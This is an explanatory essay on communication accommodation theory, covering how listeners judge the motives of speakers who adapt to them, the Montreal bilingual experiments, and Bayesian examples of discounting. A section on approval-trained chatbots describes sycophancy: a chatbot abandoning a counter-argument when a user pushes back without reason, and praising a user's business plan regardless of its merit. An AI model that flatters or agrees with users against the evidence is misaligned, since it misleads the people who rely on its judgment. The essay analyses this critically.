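# How listeners judge the motives of speakers and chatbots that adapt to them

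## Convergence and the question of why someone adapts to you

Communication accommodation theory explains why people adjust how they communicate to suit the person they are talking to, and how that person judges the adjustment. The social psychologist Howard Giles introduced it in 1973 as speech accommodation theory, because it first dealt with accents and switches between languages. He and his co-workers renamed it in 1987, when it had also come to cover gestures and other nonverbal behavior. Researchers still use and extend it. *New Directions For, and Panaceas Arising From, Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles, Markowitz and Clementson, 2025) collects chapters on families, policing, aviation and AI agents. Chatbots also adapt to their users, and often agree with them even when the facts don't support them, so the theory's account of how listeners judge adjustment is now relevant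 to chatbots too.

Suppose a woman from Madrid orders coffee in Barcelona. Her language is Spanish and the waiter's is Catalan, though he speaks both. If she orders in Catalan, she converges, which means she makes her way of communicating more like his. If she orders in Spanish, as she would at home, she maintains her own manner. If something in his greeting annoys her and she replies in a broader Madrid accent than usual, she diverges, which means she widens the difference between them. Gallois, Ogay and Giles (2005), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, treat maintenance as closely related to divergence. This makes sense from the waiter's side, since a customer who could have made the effort and didn't has apparently decided she can do without his approval.

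Convergence can be partial or full. In *Communication, context, and consequence*, Giles, Coupland and Coupland give the example of someone who speaks fifty words a minute to a partner who speaks a hundred. Speeding up to seventy-five is partial convergence, and speeding up to a hundred is full convergence. Convergence can also be "upward", toward a more prestigious way of speaking, or "downward", toward a less prestigious one. Speakers try to match how they believe the listener speaks, and that belief is often a stereotype, so a person may try to converge and end up speaking less like the listener.

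Theorists therefore distinguish between what a speaker does, what she intends and what the listener perceives. Giles and Ogay (2007), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, describe a norm in Barcelona, reported by Woolard in 1989, that Catalan was for use only between Catalans. Castilian speakers who tried speaking it were often answered in Castilian. A waiter who answers this way has converged on his customer's first language, but he intends to maintain the boundary between their groups, and she feels rebuffed.

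People converge on many things, but the most important distinction is between style and opinion. Stylistic convergence is convergence in wording, tone, dialect or language, regardless of what the speaker claims. Opinion convergence is agreement, or convergence in what the speaker claims or approves. Giles and colleagues did not separate the two sharply, and their list of converging features includes opinions alongside speech rate, pauses and posture. But one can occur without the other. Giles and colleagues also describe French Canadian shoppers in 1970s Montreal who converged in language but diverged in message by using fluent English to ask English-speaking shop assistants for a French-speaking one.

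Another reason to separate adapting style from agreeing is that an opinion can be true or false, while an accent can't. Listeners may therefore think a speaker agrees with them because they are right, but they can't explain a familiar accent that way. Most of what the theory's founders wrote concerns style, so using the theory to explain agreement needs its own evidence.

### Similarity and liking

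Giles took his first assumption from the psychologist Donn Byrne, who held that people are drawn to those who resemble them. Byrne had worked chiefly on shared attitudes, but Giles applied the idea to speech, reasoning that people can make themselves more likeable by talking more like their listeners. In the early theory, speakers therefore converge when they want the listener's approval and expect the rewards to outweigh the drawbacks.

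Adapting to one person can alienate others. Giles and Ogay imagine a student who takes on his professor's manner and gains credit for competence, but whose fellow students call him a traitor. As a real-life example of the approval motive, they give John Dean, counsel to President Nixon, who matched the formality of his language to the senators' at the Watergate hearings in 1973, presumably to convince them. Later versions of the theory added a motive that has little to do with liking, namely that people are easier to understand when they talk alike.

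The assumption also implies that the more closely a speaker matches listeners, the more warmly they will respond. This is generally true. Gallois and colleagues report that listeners find converging speakers warmer, more competent, more attractive and more cooperative. However, exceptions are not rare.

Similarity alone doesn't explain why listeners approve of one speaker who converges downward and may object to another. Giles and Ogay give an example of each. Emperor Hirohito had never addressed his subjects before Japan's defeat in the Pacific War. Afterwards he toured the countryside for years, and people expected him to speak in a formal and distant style. Instead he used the gentle, informal speech of ordinary life, often to apparent excess. His listeners approved overwhelmingly because they took it as a sign of comradeship and shared hardship. A professor who switches to colloquial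 language with students also moves closer to the audience, but the students may well find it suspicious or condescending.

The similarity assumption can be partly defended, because some disliked convergence is not convergence at all. Younger people who speak to the old in very simple sentences and a sing-song voice are adapting to a stereotype of old age, which Giles and his co-workers call overaccommodation. An alert eighty-year-old does not talk like that, so speaker and listener have become less alike, and the assumption would lead us to expect resentment. This defense works less well for foreigners who speak the local language almost perfectly. According to work by Preston that Giles and Ogay cite, listeners often distrust full, native-like fluency and feel it as controlling, so they like the speaker less even though the resemblance is greater. The theorists accounted for this by proposing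 a best distance, short of complete likeness.

Similarity cannot explain why listeners respond differently to speakers who use the same words for different reasons. Suppose that two women order coffee in identical Catalan. One learned it because she wanted to talk to people in Barcelona. The other works for a firm that requires its staff to speak Catalan to the public, and a supervisor is standing beside her. A waiter who knows all this will probably warm to the first and feel little either way about the second, though both resemble him equally. In *Attribution Processes and Interpersonal Accommodation in a Bilingual Setting*, Simard, Taylor and Giles (1976) reached a compatible conclusion from an experiment with French Canadian listeners. They found that the original model was not sufficient and had to be extended to include the causes that listeners assign.

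Similarity also explained speakers' behaviour poorly, though for a different reason. If people changed their speech only to be liked, those who diverge would have to want to be disliked, or at least care little for approval, which Gallois and colleagues found implausible. People who emphasise their own accent before an outsider are usually showing loyalty to a group. Gallois and colleagues explained this with social identity theory, which holds that people draw part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to. By 2005 they had dropped the similarity assumption from the foundations of communication accommodation theory.

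### The cause behind the act

To explain how listeners respond, the theorists borrowed from attribution theory, which studies how ordinary people explain behaviour. Fritz Heider laid its foundations in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), and Harold Kelley developed it in the following decades. Its central claim is that people respond to an act according to the cause they assign to it. The cause may lie inside the person, such as an intention or a trait, or outside, such as an order or a rule. When we think the situation made someone act, rather than her own intention, we give her less credit for an act we welcome and less blame for one we dislike. Kelley is also associated with the idea of discounting, in which people give less weight to one possible cause of an act because they can see another that would have been enough to produce it. The waiter discounts the second woman's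 goodwill because her employer's rule would have made her speak Catalan anyway.

This judgment is prone to predictable errors. People tend to overrate character and intention and to underrate circumstances. They also judge outsiders more harshly than members of their own group. According to Gallois and colleagues, listeners therefore tend to credit a member of their own group who adapts to them with good intentions, but to attribute the same act by an outsider to the situation. If that is right, the visitor from Madrid starts at a disadvantage, because listeners may think she adapted because she had to, when they would warm to a neighbour who did the same.

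According to the theory's 1982 proposition about listeners, they evaluate convergence positively if both the speaker's manner seems to them to be at the best distance from their own and the convergence is "attributed with positive intent". This intent is the motive the listener believes the speaker had, and the listener may be mistaken.

Gallois and colleagues observe that the proposition does not cover convergence that the listener attributes to a bad motive or to circumstances. They fill in these missing cases with the following examples.

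| Cause the listener assigns | Convergence | Divergence or maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | The speaker wants to be friends: favourable | The speaker wants to remind the listener that this is not her mother tongue: favourable |
| Ill will | The speaker is making fun of the listener's accent: unfavourable | The speaker wants to show disdain or lack of interest: unfavourable |
| The situation | The speaker's social role forces her to do it: less favourable, or unfavourable | The speaker has had no chance to learn how people behave in another culture: less unfavourable |

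The wording of the proposition has changed over the years, and so has what it predicts. In the 1982 version, listeners like convergence only when they see goodwill in it. A 1987 revision added that the effect is stronger when listeners think the speaker made a real effort and had a real choice. In the 2005 version, listeners tend to like convergence in any case, "especially when" they see benevolence behind it or the speaker belongs to their own group. If listeners have no idea why someone is adapting to them, the 1982 version gives them no particular reason to be pleased, while the 2005 version implies that they will be pleased by default, unless they see a bad motive or an outside cause. Which version is closer to the truth is an empirical question.

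Ingratiation, which is being agreeable to someone in order to gain their favour, fits the table badly. It is hardly ill will in the sense of mockery, and it is not pressure either, since the ingratiator chooses to do it. It is also hard to separate from ordinary convergence, because in the theory the wish for approval is a main reason people converge at all. A speaker who wants to be friends and a speaker who wants a promotion both hope that the listener will like them, and they may say the same things. The listener has to decide whether the speaker wants to be liked for its own sake or as a means to something else. If he concludes that it is a means, the speaker may end up worse off than if she had not adapted at all, a drop that can be called the ingratiation penalty.

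### Chatbots trained on approval

Approval training means training a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, on human ratings or preferences so that it gives answers people approve of. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second program to predict these choices, then adjust the model until its answers score highly with the predictor. Raters may prefer an answer because it is correct or because it takes their side, and the procedure pushes the model toward whichever quality they preferred, since the marks don't record the reason.

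Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users whether or not this is warranted. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, trace it to training data, training objectives and design choices that favour agreement over accuracy. In a typical case, a chatbot offers a counter-argument, then adopts the user's view when the user pushes back without giving a new reason. The result is opinion convergence. Sycophancy need not involve a false statement, since the user may have been right. It therefore differs from hallucination, where a model produces claims with no basis in fact.

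The theory's proposition about listeners depends on the cause they assign to a speaker's behavior, not on the speaker's real motive. Du and colleagues stress that a human flatterer acts deliberately and for his own advantage, while a chatbot has no social position to improve and no self-interest in the ordinary sense. But users can assign causes to a chatbot's agreement as easily as to a colleague's. When a chatbot responds enthusiastically to a user's business plan, he may conclude that the plan is good, that the chatbot is being kind, or that its makers built it to please him.

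That last explanation is unusual because approval training resembles two different reasons people adapt to each other. It resembles the employer's rule about speaking Catalan, an external pressure that would have produced the agreement whatever the merits of the plan. A user who sees it this way should discount the praise but think no worse of the chatbot. Approval training also resembles ingratiation, because it rewards winning the user's favour. A user who sees it that way might come to like the chatbot less than one that had never agreed with him. He may also consider the motives of the company, which does have something to gain from customers who come back.

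He has less evidence to judge by than the waiter does. Du and colleagues point out that people usually interpret flattery in light of rank and role, as when a subordinate praises a manager, and that others often witness it. A chatbot has no fixed rank, and the user may treat it as an assistant one minute and a confidant the next. The conversation is also private, so he will not see the same program agree with someone who holds the opposite view. Knowing how the chatbot was trained could make up for some of this missing evidence, provided he thinks of it while the chatbot is agreeing with him.

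## Effort and external pressure in the Canadian bilingual experiments

Researchers did much of the early testing of accommodation theory in Quebec, because many people there speak both French and English, and a switch between languages is much easier to measure than a slight shift in accent. In *Towards a theory of interpersonal accommodation through language*, Giles, Taylor and Bourhis (1973) predicted that the more effort a speaker from one language group seemed to put into converging, the more favourably listeners from the other group would rate him and the more effort they would make to adapt to him in return. They tested these predictions on bilinguals in Montreal.

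### The 1973 experiment

The listeners were eighty English Canadians who also spoke French, recruited at McGill University. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups with similar self-reported skill in French. Giles later described the procedure in *A New Approach to the Dynamics of Speech*. An experimenter told each student that the researchers had hoped to bring English and French Canadian students together in person, but that getting everyone to the same place at a convenient time was too difficult. Bilingual students at the Université de Montréal had therefore recorded descriptions of a picture. The listener was to draw the picture from one of these descriptions, and the quality of the drawing did not matter.

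The experimenter then started the tape a little too early, seemingly by accident, and apologised. The listener overheard the speaker receiving his instructions in French, including that his audience would be a bilingual English Canadian. The speaker asked which language he should use. Someone asked him in English whether he could speak English, he answered in English that he could, and he was told that the choice was up to him. The listener now knew that the speaker could speak both languages, was free to use either, and knew that his audience would understand French.

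Four groups of listeners heard the same man describe a simple harbour scene, each in a different version. The first version was entirely in French, the second mixed French and English, the third was in fluent English with a French Canadian accent, and the fourth was in halting English with many pauses and a few grammatical mistakes. The researchers expected listeners to see more effort in each version than in the one before. Wallace Lambert, a psychologist at McGill, invented this method, called the matched guise, in which one person records every version and listeners do not know that the voices belong to one speaker. Because the speaker is the same, his voice and personality cannot explain a difference in ratings. Fred Genesee describes the method in *Wallace Lambert* (2011), a Canadian Issues collection in Lambert's memory.

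After drawing the harbour, the students rated the speaker and his performance. They then recorded a description of a similar picture for the same man, who would supposedly draw it the following week.

Both predictions held. Listeners rated the speaker more favourably the more effort they thought he had put into converging. They judged the man with halting English the most considerate of the four and the most concerned to bridge the gap between the two communities. More of them also used French in their own descriptions for him than in those for any other speaker. Fourteen years later, *Speech Accommodation Theory*, by Giles, Mulac and colleagues, still cited this as the study that confirmed some of the theory's fundamental ideas.

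The preference for halting English is hard to explain by similarity, because the fluent speaker sounded much more like the listeners. But speaking English took him little effort, while the other man could have described the harbour easily in French and instead struggled through it in English for the listener's sake. Giles also lists the possible loss of cultural identity as a drawback of converging, so a French Canadian who spoke English may have given up some of that identity as well as the ease of speaking French.

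From French to the mixture to fluent English, the speaker's language becomes more like the listener's as the supposed effort rises, so similarity alone would produce the same order. Only the comparison between the two English versions separates effort from similarity, and even that result may simply reflect listeners' sympathy for someone who is struggling.

Giles and his co-workers identified fourteen ways the students adapted to the speaker in return when they made their own recordings. Some gave the whole description in French and some gave half. Others only greeted the speaker and said goodbye in French, and some used no French but said on the tape that they would speak slowly so that he could follow. When the speaker had used only French, most students replied in English and did not apologise for it.

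These replies are weaker evidence than the ratings. A student who replied in French to the halting speaker may have been returning his effort, as the theory predicts, but there was also a practical reason to use French. The man evidently found English difficult, and he would have to draw a picture from the student's words. The same reason could explain why students slowed down for him, but not why they thought he was considerate.

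### When the speaker has no choice

The overheard instructions gave the 1973 listeners information that people seldom have in ordinary conversation. Someone who hears a stranger switch to her language may not know whether he wanted to make the effort or was required to. Simard, Taylor and Giles designed their 1976 experiment to show that using another person's language does not necessarily lead that person to rate the speaker favourably or make a similar effort in return.

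Simard and colleagues also reversed the roles, so that English Canadians addressed French Canadian listeners in French or in English. In one of three conditions, the listeners knew nothing about the speaker's command of French. In the second, they knew he could speak it. In the third, outside pressure determined which language he used.

A French Canadian who hears English and knows nothing about the speaker can assume that he doesn't know French. If she knows that he can speak French, his English looks like a choice, and probably an unfriendly one. If he had to speak English, she has less reason to take offence. Obligation also matters when he speaks French to her, as it did to the waiter whose customer had to order in Catalan.

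The results, as Giles summarises them, fit this reasoning. Listeners who thought the speaker had converged to break down cultural barriers judged him very favourably, while those who attributed the same convergence to pressure judged him less favourably. When a speaker kept to English, listeners disliked it less if they thought the situation demanded English than if they thought he hadn't bothered to try.

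External pressure therefore reduced both credit and blame, as we would expect from discounting. Listeners were less pleased when a speaker had to use French, but Giles does not claim that they thought worse of that speaker than of one who had spoken English. This effect is milder than the ingratiation penalty.

Giles sorts the listeners by the cause they assigned, but a listener might have assumed a kind motive because she already liked the speaker's voice. The three conditions partly protect against this, because the researchers decided which speakers were under pressure, regardless of whom the listener liked. But a condition only makes a cause more plausible, and listeners in the same condition could still disagree about why the speaker did what he did.

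### Ability, effort and pressure

To explain these results, the researchers drew on Heider's example of someone watching a man row a boat across a stream. The observer's opinion of the rower depends on his ability, his effort, and the wind and current. A weak rower who crosses against the current has clearly worked hard, while a strong rower carried across by the current may have made almost no effort.

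In conversation, ability is the speaker's command of the listener's language or manner, and effort is how hard he tries to use it. External pressure is any rule, order or other part of the situation that pushes him one way or the other. The listener observes only whether he spoke her language, and she needs some idea of two of these factors before she can say much about the third.

Listeners' judgments about effort and pressure explain the halting speaker's success in 1973. The staged conversation had ruled out pressure, and his mistakes indicated limited ability, so listeners had to attribute his getting through the description in English to effort. They had no need to assume much effort from the fluent speaker. These judgments also explain why the original theory worked in that experiment but proved insufficient in 1976. Giles and his co-workers had predicted listeners' reactions from what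 the speaker did, which worked because everyone in 1973 knew that he was free to choose. Once listeners had different information about a speaker's freedom to choose, a prediction had to start from the cause they assigned, as the theory's later proposition on positive intent does.

Giles illustrates the point with a story from an American friend who had moved to Montreal and spoke no French. While his car had American number plates, French Canadian petrol station attendants treated him kindly when he spoke English, because they took him for a visitor. After a few months he had to switch to Quebec plates, and the same attendants, now taking him for an English Canadian, were insulted by his English. His French was no worse, but they now thought he had a reason to have learned it. They had excused a visitor's lack of French as inability, but in a local resident they apparently saw it as years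 of not making an effort. The story is only an anecdote, but it adds a complication to Heider's example of the rower: people partly control their own abilities, so a listener can blame a speaker for what he is unable to do.

### Later tests of attributed motive

The Belgian psychologist Philippe Leyens joined Giles and Bourhis for an experiment that varied what listeners knew about a speaker's attitude. Belgium has its own language conflict between Flemish and French speakers, and students from the two groups often speak English together as a neutral compromise. Flemish students in a language laboratory heard a man address them in English with a recognisable French accent. He asked them a question that demeaned the Flemish. Only half of the students switched to Flemish when the investigator had emphasised which group each side belonged to and they had known from the start that the man opposed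 Flemish aims. None switched otherwise. In a follow-up under the same conditions, the speaker asked his hostile question in French, and nearly all of the students answered in Flemish.

The man's English was equally neutral whether or not the listeners knew his views, so their different replies can't be due to his choice of language. But the researchers combined knowledge of his hostility with a reminder of group membership, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It also concerns how people answer an insult, which is more extreme than a stranger asking for petrol.

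Other researchers, including Jessica Gasiorek in work with Giles, have measured attributed motives directly, concentrating on speakers who fail to adapt. *The Effects of Accumulated Underaccommodation on Perceptions of Underaccommodative Communication and Speakers* reports one such experiment on underaccommodation, which means adjusting too little to what the listener needs. The 179 participants attempted three tasks in a row in which a speaker gave directions for a map but left out information needed to follow them. As the failures accumulated, participants inferred less positive motives for the speaker's communication. The motive they inferred on each task contributed to their overall judgment, both directly and indirectly.

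This suggests that repetition also affects how listeners judge motives. A listener can put one vague set of directions down to an oversight, but by the third set, carelessness or unwillingness begins to look more likely. The Canadian experiments could not show this because each listener judged a speaker on very little speech. But three sets of poor directions are also more frustrating than one, whatever the speaker's motive, and frustrated people may assign worse motives. The researchers inferred the role of motive from participants' answers, rather than testing it by telling some of them that the speaker was lazy and others that he was doing his best.

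Comparisons between such studies also depend on how each team measures motives and accommodation, and the field has no standard method. In *Communication accommodation theory in quantitative research* (2025), Fowler, Gasiorek and Giles were still working toward one for the theory's core constructs.

### Standing and power

In Montreal in the 1970s, English speakers were a minority with high status and French speakers a majority with lower status. The French Canadian speaker in the 1973 experiment was therefore converging on a more prestigious group, while the English Canadians who spoke French in the 1976 experiment were converging on a less prestigious one. The experiments also had different conditions, so it is risky to compare how warmly their listeners responded.

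Convergence toward the more powerful side is common and easy to explain. Giles and colleagues cite a study by Josiane Hamers of a bilingual industrial workplace in Quebec, in which foremen converged more to managers' language than to workers', and managers converged more to higher managers than to foremen. In Taiwan, van den Berg found that salespeople converged more to customers than customers did to them. A manager can easily explain a foreman's use of her language by his position, so on the theory's reasoning she should give his goodwill less credit. That explanation isn't available to a foreman whose manager speaks his language.

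Fred Genesee and Richard Bourhis provided evidence in 1988 that the approval speakers gain by converging depends on the status of the group they adapt to. They compared reactions to language switching in Montreal and Quebec City. According to Giles and colleagues, they showed that speakers who converge on a less prestigious minority can sometimes win considerable approval for doing so. One possible reason is that such a group has little power to demand the switch, so goodwill explains it better than external pressure does. This kind of convergence may also be rarer, and therefore more noticeable. The finding undermines any fixed estimate of how much approval convergence wins, since the same switch of language could be received differently in another city of the same province.

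Prestige can also outweigh similarity. Giles and Kathryn Farrar sent an interviewer to a lower-middle-class housing estate in the London region to ask housewives for their views on inflation. She spoke to a random half of them in a mild Cockney accent and to the other half in the standard accent of the BBC, using the same words and, as far as she could manage, the same manner. She then left a questionnaire with them for a few hours. The housewives who had heard the standard accent wrote 49 per cent more, although the Cockney accent was presumably closer to the way many of them spoke. They had no reason to think that the interviewer was adapting to them, so the experiment does not test convergence. It does suggest that a speaker who moves toward a listener's less prestigious accent may lose something by it, even if the listener understands the gesture.

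### Small groups, tapes and a changing city

The eighty listeners were divided into four groups of about twenty, which is few for comparing ratings of four versions. They were also students who had learned French and volunteered for an experiment, so they may well have appreciated a French Canadian's effort more than other English-speaking residents of Montreal would have.

The students in Montreal expected the speaker to draw a picture from their tape, but they never met him and did not expect to. It is hard to say how much this matters, but an experiment in Oregon suggests that it does. Giles, Knud Larsen and Harry Martin played 73 people a recording of a man with a lisp reading a poem. Those who believed he was a visiting academic they were about to meet heard less of a lisp and thought he sounded more like themselves. People may therefore hear a voice differently when they expect to meet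 the speaker and care about his opinion.

A recording also conceals what the speaker looks like. From 1977 to 1997, Bourhis ran field experiments in which a woman stopped passers-by in Montreal and asked for directions in English or French. In 1997, when a white woman asked in French, all the English speakers downtown who answered used some French, but only 75 per cent did so when the woman was Black. The two experiments from the 1970s that used recordings could not have detected this difference.

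The Canadian experiments are unusually clear because they involved whole languages, so listeners could not miss the convergence as they can with accents. Giles and Bourhis found in 1976 that West Indian immigrants in a British city believed they were moving toward the speech of their white neighbours, and listeners could not tell their speech from that of local whites. But the white residents did not feel that the immigrants were converging on them. They heard a move toward a working-class way of speaking that they wanted to lose. A listener who does not perceive convergence does not ask whether the speaker was trying hard or acting under pressure.

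Montreal has also changed since the two experiments. Both took place before 1977, when Quebec adopted Bill 101, a law that promoted French as the language of public life. Bourhis reports in Canadian Issues that pedestrians' behaviour changed over the next twenty years, although the law did not regulate how they answered strangers. The percentages below show how many people downtown answered a white woman in the language she had used.

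| Year | French speakers who answered in English | English speakers who answered in French |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 95% | 60% |
| 1979 | 100% | 70% |
| 1991 | 87% | 65% |
| 1997 | 95% | 100% |

Each percentage is based on 20 to 40 people, and Bourhis counted any English speaker who used as little as a greeting or a goodbye in French as converging. The move toward French came late, after the 1995 referendum on Quebec's separation had polarised the two communities. Bourhis, Montaruli and Amiot report in *Language planning and French-English bilingual communication* that both language groups overwhelmingly converged in the 1997 round, which had 482 participants.

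Bourhis suggests that the law's effects carried over into private encounters, and that the choice of language may be losing its meaning as a statement about the two groups. If he is right, a polite answer in French is now weaker evidence about the person who gives it. In 1977 four in ten English speakers kept to English, but by 1997 nearly all of them answered in French. The field experiments recorded only what passers-by said, and nobody asked the women what they thought of the passers-by, so it is a conjecture that the reward for speaking French has shrunk. But a habit that everyone shares can work much like a rule, so the ratings of the 1970s may not hold in a city where the habit has changed.

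The experiments also tested only stylistic convergence. Giles suggested that the same principles might apply when people laugh at tasteless jokes or agree with dubious statements to win approval. He mentions an English politician who changed from his Rolls-Royce to a Mini before each visit to his constituency. Voters who knew about the switch might have judged him differently from the man with halting English, though both made an effort to seem closer to their audience. Neither Canadian experiment included a speaker who visibly wanted something from the listener.

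## How a listener infers a motive, with a worked calculation

The students in Montreal who heard a man struggle through a description in English had to infer his motive from what he did. Attribution theorists had already proposed rules for such inferences, and the rules are easier to examine as a calculation with probabilities. The calculation also distinguishes having reason only to withhold credit from a speaker who adapts to the listener and having reason to think worse of her, which are easy to confuse.

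### Discounting, augmentation and correspondent inference

Kelley (1973), in *The processes of causal attribution*, brought together his work on how people find causes for what others do, including the discounting principle. The waiter in Barcelona applied this principle in giving a customer less credit for speaking Catalan because her employer required it. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, imagine a museum visitor who drops five dollars into a "pay what you can" jar. If a stern attendant is watching, we learn less from the gift about the visitor's generosity.

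Under Kelley's augmentation principle, when a person acts despite a drawback or an obstacle, the observer gives more weight to whatever drove her. If the jar is missing and the visitor leaves her money anyway, the observer concludes that she must have wanted to give it. Augmentation helped the man with halting English because his poor command of the language was the obstacle.

How far an observer should discount one cause after learning of another depends on how he thinks they combine. If either cause would have been enough alone, as with the employer's rule, then once he finds one, the act is no longer evidence for the other. If the act needed both causes, finding one doesn't count against the other. A foreigner who speaks good Catalan needed both lessons and a reason to use them, so hearing about the lessons shouldn't make the waiter doubt the reason.

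Edward Jones and Keith Davis published their theory of correspondent inference in 1965. An inference is correspondent when the observer describes the person in the same terms as the act, for example by concluding from a considerate act that the person is considerate. To decide whether this is justified, the observer compares what the person did with what they could have done instead and looks for effects that only the chosen act would have, which Jones and Davis called noncommon effects. JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, gives the example of someone who cancels a holiday to volunteer at a shelter. Volunteering helps other people and the holiday wouldn't have, so we infer that the volunteer cares about helping.

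The customer in Barcelona will get her coffee in either language. Ordering in Catalan also pleases the waiter and lets her practise the language, so he can't tell from one order which of these she cared about. The more noncommon effects an act has, meaning effects the alternative would not have had, the less it reveals about any one motive.

Jones and Davis also held that an act reveals little about a person when most people would approve of it, and more when they would not. Someone who openly disagrees with a group probably means what she says, but agreement is weak evidence of conviction because it is usually welcome. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, ask whether a senator who defends abortion rights before a liberal audience believes in them or is pandering. If she had made the same speech to opponents of abortion, few people would doubt that she meant it.

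### The calculation

Suppose the listener considers only two explanations for a speaker's convergence, goodwill and some other motive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of goodwill after convergence as

P(goodwill | converge) = P(goodwill) × P(converge | goodwill) / P(converge)

where the vertical bar means "given". The formula for the other motive has the same form. Dividing one by the other cancels P(converge), which leaves

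P(goodwill | converge) / P(other motive | converge) = [P(goodwill) / P(other motive)] × [P(converge | goodwill) / P(converge | other motive)]

The left side is the odds of goodwill after convergence. The right side is the odds before convergence, called the prior odds, multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable convergence is under each motive. The probability of goodwill is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

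The figures below are invented for illustration. In each case the listener starts undecided, with a probability of goodwill of 0.5, or odds of 1. In the first case, adapting to the listener takes effort and the speaker is free not to do it. Half of well-meaning speakers would make the effort, but only one in ten indifferent speakers would. A well-meaning speaker is therefore five times as likely to adapt (0.5/0.1 = 5), so seeing the speaker adapt raises the odds of goodwill from 1 to 5 and the probability to 5/6, or 0.83.

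| Situation | P(converge given goodwill) | P(converge given other motive) | Ratio | Goodwill if she converges | Goodwill if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly and free | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Required by a rule | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| She may want a favour | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

When a rule requires convergence, nearly everyone complies whatever they feel, so the listener learns nothing about their motives. Someone who wants a favour has a stronger reason to converge than someone who wishes the listener well, so convergence lowers the probability of goodwill to 0.36.

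External pressure therefore reduces the credit a speaker gets for converging. It lowers the ratio toward 1, but not below 1 as long as it acts equally on everyone. Convergence counts against a speaker only if the listener has in mind a motive that makes convergence more likely than goodwill does.

The last column gives the comparison needed to show an ingratiation penalty. When the speaker may want a favour and does not converge, the probability of goodwill is 0.83, because most people who wanted something would have tried harder to please. A job candidate who contradicts her interviewer can therefore seem to have more goodwill, though he may still decide not to hire her.

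The prior can also represent the head start that Gallois and colleagues expect listeners to give their own group. If a listener puts a neighbour's goodwill at 0.8 before she speaks, and she then converges in the hope of a favour, the estimate falls only to 0.69. For an outsider who starts at 0.2 and chooses to make a demanding effort, it rises to 0.56. The outsider still ends up behind the neighbour, although her behaviour was much better evidence of goodwill.

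### Lost credit and active dislike

How much a listener likes a speaker depends on which bad motive he suspects, as well as on how probable he thinks goodwill is. Suppose he gives goodwill a probability of 0.5, and indifference and wanting a favour 0.25 each. As before, a well-meaning speaker converges half the time, someone who wants a favour nine times in ten, and an indifferent speaker one time in ten. After the speaker converges, the probability of goodwill is still 0.5, but the probability that she wants a favour has risen to 0.45 and that of indifference has fallen to 0.05. If he would rather be ignored than used, he now likes her less.

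Research on generosity suggests that people often get less credit for a good deed when their motive is self-interested, but that others don't think badly of them. *Virtue Discounting*, a set of analyses of how people judge good deeds, found that learning someone did a deed for the sake of reputation lowered ratings of their virtue about twice as much as learning only that the deed was public. Even so, the ratings stayed slightly above the midpoint of the scale. That looks like lost credit, though participants might not have placed someone who had done nothing at the midpoint.

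The review *No good deed goes unpunished* identifies two situations in which generosity is most likely to have negative social consequences: when observers infer strategic or selfish motives, and when they think the helpful act is bad for them. The second has a counterpart in opinion convergence, since a friend who praises a bad business plan may cost the listener money even if she meant well.

Goodwill also covers several motives. *Relationship-Based Motives for Helping* (2025) reports four studies with 1,882 participants on helpers who wanted, for example, to show care or to strengthen a relationship. Participants judged these motives morally worse than selfless ones but better than selfish ones, such as building a reputation. A speaker who converges because she wants to be friends probably falls between the two, but a calculation with only two motives has to assign her one of them.

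### What agreement is worth as evidence

The same rule applies to what a listener learns about his own opinion when somebody agrees with it. Suppose he thinks the probability that he is right is 0.5, and a friend agrees with him 90 per cent of the time when he is right and 30 per cent of the time when he is wrong. The ratio of these rates is 3, so her agreement raises the probability to 0.75. If a source agrees 95 per cent of the time when he is right and 85 per cent when he is wrong, the ratio is about 1.12, and its agreement raises the probability only to 0.53.

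He can learn more when such a source disagrees. It disagrees 5 per cent of the time when he is right and 15 per cent when he is wrong, so one objection lowers his confidence that he is right from 0.5 to 0.25. It would take ten independent agreements from this source to move him as far as one from the friend. Ten agreements from one person or program about the same plan are unlikely to be independent.

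These figures don't take motive into account. An affectionate aunt and a salesman may both agree with a listener 85 per cent of the time when he is wrong, and their agreement is then equally poor evidence. He has reason to like the aunt more, but not to believe her more. Even a listener who reasons perfectly can therefore think better of one speaker than another without being more influenced by her.

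In practice, the listener often has to judge the plan and the person together. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to be talking to the candid friend or to the source that agrees with nearly everything. If he is certain that his plan is good, agreement lowers the probability that he is talking to the candid friend only from 0.5 to 0.49, because both would have agreed. If he knows the plan is bad, agreement lowers it to 0.26. He can therefore test for flattery better by asking about something he knows is wrong, but someone convinced of his own ideas will seldom think to do this.

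People seem to make such joint inferences. *What people learn from punishment* reports experiments in which participants saw an authority decide how to punish an act. Participants who thought the authority was just took a harsh punishment as a sign that the act was wrong. Those who already had a view of the act judged the authority's motives by whether the punishment was proportionate. The researchers' model, in which observers infer the beliefs and aims behind a choice, predicted these changes of opinion. Punishment is very different from agreement, but in both cases observers learn about two unknowns from one choice, and what they already believe about one affects what they learn about the other.

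### Taking behaviour at face value

Kelley compared the ordinary person to an intuitive scientist. *Attribution Theory* recounts that researchers on judgment doubted at the time whether people handle probabilities well. The best-known reason for doubt in this area is the correspondence bias, the tendency to infer a lasting trait or attitude from behaviour that the situation can explain.

In a 1967 experiment that Gilbert and Malone describe, Jones and Victor Harris had participants read an essay for or against Fidel Castro. Some learned that the writer had chosen his side, and others that his debate coach had assigned it. Jones and Harris expected readers to conclude nothing about the writer's beliefs from an assigned essay. Those readers did draw weaker conclusions than readers of a chosen essay, but they still thought the writer believed what he had written to some extent.

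Gilbert and Malone argue that the bias has several distinct causes. An observer may not notice the pressure, or may have unrealistic expectations of how people behave under it. Knowing about the pressure may also distort how he sees the behaviour. Or he may first assume that people's behaviour reflects their character, then correct too little for the circumstances. A waiter who hasn't heard of the employer's rule makes the first mistake. Telling him about the rule would correct it, but wouldn't help a waiter who already knows the rule and is too busy to think about it.

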